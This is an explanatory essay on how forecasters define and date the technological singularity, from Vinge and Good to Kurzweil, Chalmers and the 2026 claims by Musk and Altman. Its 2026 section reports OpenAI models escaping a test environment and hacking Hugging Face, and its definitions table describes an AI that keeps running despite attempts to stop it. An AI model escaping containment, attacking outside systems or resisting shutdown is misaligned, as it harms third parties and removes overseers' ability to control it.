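# The technological singularity and the technologies it would require: why forecasters date them separately

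## What the singularity means and what would have to come first

A technological singularity is a supposed point, or period, at which greater-than-human machine intelligence changes human affairs in ways that past experience could not have predicted. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to popularize the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium that March, he predicted that the technology to create a superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended."

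The first half of that prediction dates a technology, a machine or an altered brain that outthinks people. The second half dates a change in who or what directs the course of events, and only the words "shortly after" connect it to the first. A person could expect superhuman machines by some year and still expect laws, institutions and physical constraints to keep the human world recognizable for generations afterwards.

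Vinge defended those words briefly. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of even more intelligent entities, on an even shorter time scale. He drew his best analogy from evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would be ahead of humans by a comparable margin. He expected the "Post-Human era" to start a month or two, or perhaps a day or two, after the breakthrough, and admitted that he had only analogies for what it would be like.

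He was more careful about the years. He would be surprised, he wrote, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The event in question is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, so the range covers only the first half of the prediction; the second half has no range of its own. (Thirty years from 1993 ends in 2023, so the essay's opening forecast is also seven years tighter than the range in its body.)

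Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with notes he added ten years later, in 2003, keeps the range of years but shows how long "shortly after" could be. The notes distinguish between a hard and a soft takeoff. Takeoff now means the period between AI that can automate AI research and superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Vinge was describing a slightly different period, the transition to superhuman control, which lasts a few hundred hours in a hard takeoff and decades, perhaps more than a century, in a soft one. If the transition began in 2030, the human era might end that year or last past 2130, and Vinge's dating of the technology would be equally correct in both cases.

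He had reasons for taking the fast version seriously. In a later essay for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Gizmodo excerpted, he pointed to malicious software such as the Slammer worm, and to early humans, who could change their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. Neither is strong evidence that the singularity could happen within hours. A worm is a finished program that copies itself onto existing machines, so its speed has little bearing on how long it takes to design a better mind. Early humans were fast only relative to other animals, and the changes they made still took many thousands of years.

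Nor did the first half of the prediction depend on AI alone. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

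Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, and he singled out the internet as the fastest-moving project. Forecasters today write almost entirely about the first route, AI. Vinge could give all four routes one range of years because they all depend on computer hardware, and he based his forecast on its steady improvement over decades. The first three routes need better hardware directly, and in 2003 he added that the biological one needs it indirectly.

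### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word and the argument both predate Vinge, but they have different origins. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after his friend's death in 1957, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how ever-accelerating technological progress and changes in the way people live seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit, and both mathematicians would have understood the word that way. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge noticed this and thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas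 Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

The idea of an ultraintelligent machine comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined it as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

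Most of the argument holds, but "unquestionably" is too strong. The premises imply that the machine could design a better successor, but not how much better it would be, how long it would take or how much it would cost. An explosion needs favorable answers to all three questions at every round. Good (1962) had earlier offered a suggestive guess about the costs. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there one could probably reach a human baby at many times the expense, and a small percentage more would buy "the baby Newton and better". If he was right, matching a genius would cost only slightly more than matching an ordinary person, and a machine that reached the ordinary level would soon pass the genius.

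Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or human thought, or both, and that the first one would most likely incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry. (Today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks.) He considered it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He concluded that the intelligence explosion would then "transform society in an unimaginable way", according to the version reproduced on organism.earth, a website that collects quotations. Like Vinge's 1993 prediction, Good's gives a date for the machine but none for the social consequence that follows from it.

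Later writers did not always distinguish between these ideas. The philosopher David Chalmers reports that people now often use "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself, and his paper *The Singularity* restates Good's argument under that name. A date for "the singularity" may therefore refer to the first superhuman machine, a runaway process among machines, or the end of human affairs as anyone has known them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave separate dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

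### From inputs to a changed society

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) split the prediction into three claims that can be judged separately: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; if it arrives, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion; and such an explosion could destroy everything people value or, if controlled, benefit humanity enormously. They also warned against detailed stories about the future, because a story can be improbable even when each step is probable. For example, if each of four steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all four happen is only about 41%.

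Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer a more recent division that suits the question of dates better. Their report for the American research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguishes three stages. Capability begins when an AI system can first do a given thing, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or ordinary work. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. The report synthesizes other people's forecasts, and language models drafted most of its text under human direction and checking, so its stages are a way to sort claims and provide no evidence of how much time will separate them.

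In a footnote, Sarma and colleagues mention a possible fourth notion, defined by inputs such as the amount of computation used to train a system, which they treat as a supplementary rule of thumb for policy. Inputs appeal to regulators because they are comparatively easy to observe, but a given level of input does not determine what the resulting system can do, and developers may not disclose the key figures. For dating purposes, inputs still come first, followed by capability, deployment and then transformation, because many forecasts, including Vinge's, start from inputs.

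The inference can fail at the first of these links, as Vinge knew. He described an August 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about how far the computers of the day fell short of the human brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest machines were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the shortfall might be ten orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every two years, a gap of three orders of magnitude closes in about 20 years (ten doublings) and a gap of ten orders in about 66 (33 doublings).

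In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that the strongest argument against the singularity was that people might have the raw computing power but never learn to organize the parts so that they behave in a superhuman way. He offered a half-joking law for such a world, in which the best achievable effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in software, and a thousandfold improvement would add only about ten times as much as a single doubling. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined the result as an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which software projects failed on an ever larger scale until demand for better chips disappeared too. He still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic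 outcome for the near future.

The later links concern what happens once the capability exists. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labor impact until 2045. Let *C* be the year in which the capability first exists, *d* the delay until wide deployment, and *s* the further delay until the effects show up across society. The transformation then falls in the year *C* + *d* + *s*. The researcher's prediction is about *C* and the economist's is about the sum, so both can be right if *d* and *s* total at least fifteen years. The predictions conflict only if the researcher also expects a shorter delay, and then the disagreement is about the delay rather than what AI will be able to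 do in 2030.

It is unclear how long the delay might be. Factories took decades to turn electricity into higher productivity. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, though rapid adoption does not by itself amount to transformation. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own deployment.

Different decisions also need different dates. A dangerous capability can matter while it is still inside a laboratory, so Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to the first stage. They would let labor and education policy follow the economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust.

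Capability, deployment and effect probably won't follow one another so neatly. Good's argument is almost entirely about the capability stage. A machine that designs better machines could set off an intelligence explosion without ever being released to the public, and its makers could go from AGI to superintelligence with little deployment in between. Effects can also come early. Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs, and "true" technological unemployment to appear, during the approach to the singularity, so part of the transformation would come before the superhuman machine. The stages can accommodate this if they are applied to one capability at a time. A system that can do bookkeeping has its own dates for capability, deployment and effect, and all three may come before a system that can do everything exists.

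Forecasters give different dates for even a single stage when they test for different things. RAND (2025), in an earlier report with the Centre for Future Generations, defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and found a plausible window of 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier. The main definition in the 2026 report omits the word "cognitive", so read literally it also covers physical work such as nursing and bricklaying. Other tests that Sarma and colleagues collect require the AI to match the best human professionals, pursue complex goals without human direction, or automate nearly all of AI research. One, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date has moved by decades when the question asked about the full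 automation of labor instead of machines that outperform people at every task. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants changed their policy recommendations dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

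## Whether arrival is an event or a process

A date for the singularity depends on what its author would count as arrival. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings of the term:

- accelerating change, with technology and the economy growing exponentially or faster;
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of better tools;
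- an intelligence explosion, as in Good's argument;
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route;
- a prediction horizon, beyond which present knowledge is no guide;
- a phase transition to a new form of organization, such as machines succeeding humanity;
- a complexity disaster, in which a more interconnected world becomes more productive but less stable until it reaches a crisis;
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down;
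- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, consider plausible.

Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, also found people confused about whether the important thing was a point in time, a unique turn in history, the whole process or the long trend behind it. Two people could therefore agree on everything that will happen in the next fifty years and still date the singularity differently.

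Arguments about dates mostly involve four kinds of arrival. The narrowest is the first machine that is better than humans at designing machines, which is the only skill Good's argument requires. This is a capability milestone, so in principle it has a date.

Good expected runaway growth in ability to come next. Anyone who uses "singularity" only for this growth would not say it had arrived until machine-designed machines kept producing better ones at a rapid pace, which might never happen.

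Vinge called the singularity an event, the point at which the future becomes unpredictable and people must discard their old models. But predictability depends on who is predicting, and when. If rapid change alone makes the future unpredictable, the point where prediction fails moves forward as time passes. Nobody in 1900 could have described the year 2000, yet 1900 was not a singularity. The point stays at a fixed date only if something specific causes prediction to fail there, such as minds smarter than any human taking over important decisions.

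Sandberg's list has no separate entry for the merger of humans with machines. Vinge treated close links between people and computers as one route to superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil considers the merger to be the singularity itself and places it in the mid-2040s, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people predict long-term technological change.

### Definitions that contradict each other

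The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the singularity into three major schools and separated each school's modest core claim from its stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past understates what is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date future technologies, including AI, with fair precision |
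| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future without being as smart as those minds |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds, which makes a feedback loop | The loop surges to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits, and not necessarily along a smooth curve |

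The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 and expects smarter-than-human AI before then. That person is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible under the strong Event Horizon claim. They are also assuming that research will continue at its old pace after machines take it over, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

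The dates depend heavily on the choice of school. A strong believer in Accelerating Change can read the dates of both human-level AI and a transformed world off the same curve. A strong believer in the Intelligence Explosion would put the second date soon after the first, whatever the curve looks like. A strong believer in the Event Horizon would see no sense in dating anything after the first smarter-than-human mind. So a forecaster cannot consistently take a date from Kurzweil's curve and justify the word "singularity" with the strong form of Vinge's argument.

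That strong form probably goes too far anyway. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To predict its moves, a person would have to play as well as it did. But a weak player who can't predict any of its moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, people might still be able to predict some things about a world with superhuman minds, particularly outcomes rather than methods.

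The inflexion-point definition conflicts with nearly all the others. Sandberg modeled it with the logistic equation *X*′ = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*, where *X* is knowledge, *K* is the most that anyone can ever know and *r* sets the speed. Knowledge grows fastest when *X* = *K*/2, so the singularity occurs when people have learned half of what there is to learn, and progress then slows. Someone who defines the singularity as runaway growth would place it where the curve is steepening, or deny that the curve contains one. Yudkowsky objected to an older definition of this kind because it marks a point on a curve with no argument that anything follows from it.

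### The case for a threshold

Once machines are good enough to take over the work of improving AI, earlier progress may be a poor guide to what follows. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on whether each splitting atom causes, on average, more or less than one other to split. If each improvement to an AI leads to an average of 0.9 further improvements of the same size, one improvement yields about ten in all before the chain dies out. If the average is 1.1, the chain keeps growing. A small increase in the average can therefore turn a process that needs constant human effort into one that sustains itself.

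Human labor provides another reason to expect a threshold. People have always used tools to make better tools, but someone has always done part of the work at human speed. If people do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast machines doing the rest can speed up the whole by only a factor of ten. If they do a hundredth, the limit is a factor of a hundred. When people do none of it, this limit disappears, although the machines may still have to wait for experiments or chips.

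Neither argument establishes how long the change would take, so even a perfectly sharp threshold could have slow consequences. If each improvement leads to an average of 1.1 more, the number of improvements per round grows a thousandfold in about 73 rounds. That would take about ten weeks if each round lasted a day, but about 73 years if each lasted a year.

Chalmers's version of the argument, from 2010, states the time for each step separately. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

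1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (within decades).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long (roughly the sum of those periods).

Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers supports the first premise partly with an argument from brain emulation: the brain is a machine, people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior, and the simulation will be AI. The third premise rests on Good's reasoning.

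Chalmers deliberately chose long periods so that the conclusion would be conservative but still interesting. He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps, and noted that some people would say days for the last one. He was more cautious about the first step, human-level AI. He thought the main bottleneck was software rather than hardware, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades of 2010. He put the probability of it coming before 2100 at more than one half.

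If AI arrived in 2040 and each of the two later steps took 25 years, superintelligence would arrive in 2090, and a person could spend a whole career in between. If the steps took days, people would call it an event. Chalmers's premises are the same in both cases, so someone can accept his whole argument and still reject the sudden version. In *When Is “Soon”?*, the economist Robin Hanson contrasted Chalmers's broad periods with the scenarios Yudkowsky preferred, such as an apparently harmless machine in a basement that grows over a weekend until it can take over the world.

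Chalmers also describes a stricter sense of "singularity" in which speed goes to infinity. Suppose processors double in speed for every two years of their designers' work, and the designers are AI systems that run on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years. This would give the singularity an exact date, but physical limits would end the doubling before then. Chalmers's own definition, which he calls the core sense, requires only Good's loop, with or without the speed-up.

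A threshold can also appear without any acceleration. Sandberg sets out a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If people score between 100 and 102 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain one point a year, machines take a century to reach the bottom of the human range and then cross it in two years. Researchers tracking the score would see it rise steadily, but everyone else would experience the crossing as an event. The effect depends on the human range being narrow, which may be true of some abilities but not others.

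The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, offers a way to quantify this disagreement. The method extends the past trend in some measure of progress and calculates how many years of progress at the old rate a new advance represents. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new program came out 250 points above the trend, the discontinuity would be five years. In records of computer chess, AI Impacts found a jump of just over five years in 2007. The result depends on which measure of progress the researcher picks and on their judgment about how to extend the trend.

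Jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. It excluded cases where a number goes from zero to one, because those are trivial. When a company makes the first scooter of a new brand, for example, the number of such scooters rises by infinitely many years' worth of progress. Similarly, definitions that begin with "the first machine that…" make arrival an event by definition, even if the previous machine was almost as good.

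An intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity by this measure, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. If the steps sped up quickly enough, though, people would struggle to tell the difference. Someone who believes in the threshold therefore needs to predict only a feedback loop that runs unusually fast and far, not a sudden leap. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world, so it wanted a specific reason to expect this one to be exceptional.

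It also considered the possibility that smooth technical progress has abrupt consequences. For example, boats may improve steadily until one can reach the next island. The reply is that if crossing some line is worth a hundred times more than falling just short of it, people will spend heavily to cross it early, so the first product across will be very expensive. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, with a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness. The reply is weaker where the prize is control rather than profit, since whoever reaches an island first might claim it, however much their boat cost.

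AI Impacts concluded that none of the arguments justified assigning a large jump a higher probability than the very low base rate for all technologies, and it called the question open. Its assessment dates from early 2018, so it does not cover the AI systems that now help write software and do research.

### The case for a gradual build-up

The most widely read statement of the gradual view is Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and has an obvious interest in presenting the change as manageable. He argues mainly that people get used to each advance. They were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph, and soon began to wonder when it would write a beautiful novel. In 2020 a forecast of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded wild, but the five years did not feel that way to the people who lived through them. He concludes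 that the singularity happens "bit by bit" and that progress is "one smooth curve".

Altman also described several simultaneous feedback loops. AI tools help researchers build better AI, revenue from AI pays for more data centers, and robots may eventually build other robots. No single invention is decisive in his account. He called the first loop a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it differs from a system that rewrites its own code without human help.

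In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, says that the point at which AI mainly improves itself is slowly arriving, but that people have used tools to make better tools since they worked flint, and in computing since the compiler (a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions). If he is right, self-improvement has no starting date, and its share of the work has been rising. The argument about human labor still applies to the end of that rise, because the last human step could matter far more than the earlier ones.

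AI's uneven abilities are another reason to doubt that the singularity will arrive at a single moment. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Chalmers had assumed such a scale for simplicity and noted that critics might question it. Without one, AI can overtake people only ability by ability, in different years. But the threshold argument does not depend on general intelligence, because only AI's ability to improve AI has to cross the threshold. AI Impacts likewise observed that the self-improvement loop could begin well before anyone recognized AI as human-level in general.

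The gradual view also has a problem, which comes from its usual assumption that ability grows exponentially. If ability grows as e^(*rt*), then over the next *s* years it multiplies by e^(*rs*), whatever the starting date *t*. The curve therefore looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. Altman mentions this to reassure people that living through the singularity will feel manageable. But the neuroscientist Anil Seth, also in Live Science, concludes that a feeling of being at a critical point is worthless as evidence, because people would have it anywhere on the curve. He thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

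Claims of a gradual singularity are also difficult to test because almost anything can confirm them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, notes that on Altman's version each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Testing such a claim requires a measured rate or a stated level of change.

### Kurzweil's two dates

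Kurzweil attached dates to the gradual view. In a passage from his 2005 book, reproduced in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he defines the singularity as a "future period" in which change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition is closer to a process, although Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break.

Fisher and Severini explain that the dates come from what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. Any one technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, forming an S-curve. Another technology then takes over and builds on what the last one achieved. Put end to end, the S-curves make one long exponential curve. Sandberg adds that, on Kurzweil's account, the rate of exponential growth itself increases because people put more resources into whatever is working.

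Human-level AI, in 2029, is one point on that curve. A machine that matches a person enters a world that already has billions of people, and on a smooth curve its arrival does not immediately bring everything that follows. Growth has to continue until machine intelligence is vastly greater and humans have essentially merged with it, which Kurzweil expects around 2045. In those sixteen years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows 256-fold, and one that doubles every year grows about 65,000-fold. A gradualist therefore has a principled reason to date the technology and the transformation separately, because they are at different heights on the same curve.

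The reasoning holds only if human-level AI does not much change the curve. Yudkowsky objects to extending Moore's law past smarter-than-human AI, and if he is right, 2045 is too late a date for the singularity for someone who accepts 2029 for human-level AI. Kurzweil can reply that his law already includes feedback, since each generation of technology helps to create the next. The disagreement is over whether an AI that does AI research is another tool in a long series or the first tool that does not need a user.

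Smooth curves have also misled people before. Fisher and Severini recount how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### The claims of 2026

On July 22, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." He was replying to a post that listed five recent advances in AI, according to *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Three were in mathematics: progress on a problem of Paul Erdős's in April, the disproof of his unit distance conjecture in May, and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. The other two were in computer security. Anthropic had announced that its Project Glasswing had found many previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI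 models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

These achievements are striking, and they fit a loose definition of the singularity, such as accelerating change. But none of them involved an AI designing a better AI, so they are at most indirect evidence for the kind of singularity Good had in mind.

Altman followed three days later, saying on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the term as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, but quotes no definition from Altman. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports him as adding that AI had advanced along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. That agrees with the smooth curve he described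 in his 2025 essay. The essay's opening line, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," is harder to reconcile with a smooth curve, because an event horizon is a boundary. The same paragraph says that humanity is close to building superintelligence, so for Altman the singularity begins before superintelligence exists. In Good's account, the explosion cannot begin until an ultraintelligent machine exists.

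Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more careful. On May 20, after Google's annual developer conference, he said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Hassabis described the current progress in AI agents as a dress rehearsal rather than the event itself. His description allows for both a long process and a distinct event. Shivam also reports that Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that he believed AGI had effectively been achieved. Later, according to The Week, Huang dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The two statements are consistent if AGI is a technology and the singularity is a separate claim about what comes after it.

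In a Business Insider interview reported by The Week, the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the event and the process by comparing the singularity to falling into a black hole. A person who falls in glides over the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, while everything still seems the same as before. A singularity of this kind would have an exact date that nobody could identify at the time. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies, but there is no equivalent formula for AI. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He thought that current systems could not keep learning, so using one was like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

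Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had said what they meant by the singularity. He went through the definitions himself.

Marcus first considered growth beyond human control. People can still shut these systems down, he wrote, and the Hugging Face hack began with a test that a human at OpenAI had launched. A physical firewall or OpenAI's ordinary safety filters would have prevented it. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were carrying out a task people had given them and had no goals of their own or ability to sustain themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who says that humans have already lost control. It is less reassuring about the future, because Marcus also says that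 people keep the systems running mainly out of greed, and the ability to shut them down provides little control if nobody is willing to use it.

Marcus's case is easiest to make about the merger of humans and machines. Brain-computer interfaces have not made people much smarter, and he thinks reaching Kurzweil's goal could take decades or even centuries. His only comment on predictability is that he does not think people have lost the ability to see ahead.

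Marcus tested AI against Good's definition using a list of ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. By Marcus's count, the AI of mid-2026 could do no more than two. That would show that the singularity had not arrived if it required a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, as Good's wording does. But Good's mechanism requires less, because a system that writes mediocre screenplays might still be able to design a better successor. The list does not test for that ability.

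Marcus also points out that companies have begun to rehire people after boasting that AI had let them cut staff. If so, deployment is going less well than its promoters said, but that leaves open what the best system in a laboratory can do. He expects no singularity this decade and doubts that there will ever be a "single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity. Altman, whom he was attacking, also says that there was no single moment, so they disagree about how much has already changed and whether to call that change a singularity.

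The table lists the main definitions, each with an observation that would confirm the singularity had arrived under that definition. Most proponents never specified such an observation, so the last column gives the one each definition implies.

| What counts as arrival | Associated with | Event or process | Observation that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine better than people at designing machines | Good | Event | An AI system, without human help, designs a successor that beats the best system people can design |
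| Runaway growth in ability | Yudkowsky, Chalmers | Either, depending on speed | Several generations of AI, each designed by the one before, bring rapid gains that do not shrink |
| Loss of predictability | Vinge | Event | Forecasting methods that used to work fail across many fields once superhuman systems make the main decisions |
| Merger of humans and machines | Kurzweil | Process | Large numbers of people use direct links to computers and far outperform everyone else at intellectual work |
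| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Process | Broad measures of technical progress keep doubling, at constant or shrinking intervals, for decades |
| Inflexion point | An older definition that Yudkowsky criticized | Event, visible only afterwards | The pace of progress reaches a peak and then declines for good |
| Loss of control | Jackson | Event | An AI system sets its own goals, sustains itself and keeps running despite attempts to stop it |
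| Gradual transformation | Altman | Process | Research and economic output grow several times faster than before, and the increase lasts for years |

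## Dating the enabling technologies

To date an enabling technology, forecasters tend to start with its inputs, because the price of a chip in five years is easier to predict than when someone will invent a better learning algorithm. They estimate how much of an input the technology would need, project a trend in that input's cost or performance, and find the year when the trend reaches the requirement.

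If the requirement is *R*, the current level is *C* and the level multiplies by *g* every year, the level will reach the requirement in ln(*R*/*C*) / ln *g* years. Because of the logarithm, even a large error in the requirement has a limited effect on the date. If computers double in power every two years, a forecaster who sets the requirement ten times too low gets a date less than seven years too early. An error in the doubling time is often worse, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion.

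### Comparing computers with brains

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. He reasoned that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to do the retina's job. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gave him 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

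In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil instead counted connections, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to match one brain in 2009, a $4,000 machine to do so in 2019, and $1,000 to buy the equivalent of a thousand brains in 2029. His dates for human-level AI and the singularity rely on the same kind of projection.

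Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gave a range for the brain's computing power. The low end was Moravec's 10^14 operations per second. For the high end, about 10^17, Bostrom assumed that every signal at every synapse (the junction between two neurons) matters. The best supercomputers of the time performed a little over 10^12 operations per second, and he considered doubling times of 12 to 18 months. At those rates, supercomputers would reach the low end between about 2004 and 2008 and the high end between about 2014 and 2023.

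The hardware part of these forecasts has held up well. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, reached Kurzweil's figure in 2012 or 2013, a few years late, and passed 10^17 in 2018. Single graphics cards had passed 10^14 by about 2020, if low-precision arithmetic counts, much as Moravec expected. Kurzweil's forecast of a $4,000 brain was less accurate, since a high-end graphics card in 2019 was still roughly a hundred times too slow.

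Crossing those thresholds did not produce a human-level machine. A laboratory with a powerful enough supercomputer in 2005 had no human-level program to run on it. Moravec was partly right, because AI advanced very quickly in the decade he named, but the advances came from data centers full of chips rather than one cheap computer.

Bostrom expected neuroscientists to learn enough about the brain's architecture and learning rules for programmers to copy them, which would solve the software problem. He saw a strong case for superintelligence within the first third of the 21st century, but in a later postscript he put its probability by 2033 below 50%. Supercomputers were improving about as fast as he had predicted, so his doubts were presumably not about hardware.

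### Separate requirements for a brain emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the problem of emulating a brain into scanning, modelling and simulation. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as the original would. Its makers would need to master all three steps, but they would not need to understand intelligence.

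Scanning means preserving a brain, cutting it into extremely thin slices and imaging them finely enough to show single synapses. Modelling turns the images into an emulation that a computer can run. This requires software that can trace each neuron from slice to slice, and neuroscientists must be able to tell how a synapse behaves from its appearance. Simulation needs memory and processing power, plus a simulated body and surroundings for the emulation.

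Only the last of these comes with a convenient trend, and even there the requirement depends on how much detail matters. The roadmap gives a separate estimate for each level of detail, including these:

| What the model has to reproduce | Operations per second | Earliest year for a suitable supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire and the connections between them | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrical behavior within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
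| Chemical concentrations within each neuron | 10^25 | 2044 |
| Random behavior of single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

Participants at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap leaned towards the first three levels. The third level needs ten million times as much computing power as the first but is dated only 25 years later, because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that supercomputers would keep doubling in speed about every 13 months. Frontier, in the United States, became the first machine to pass 10^18 calculations per second in 2022, three years after the earliest of these dates.

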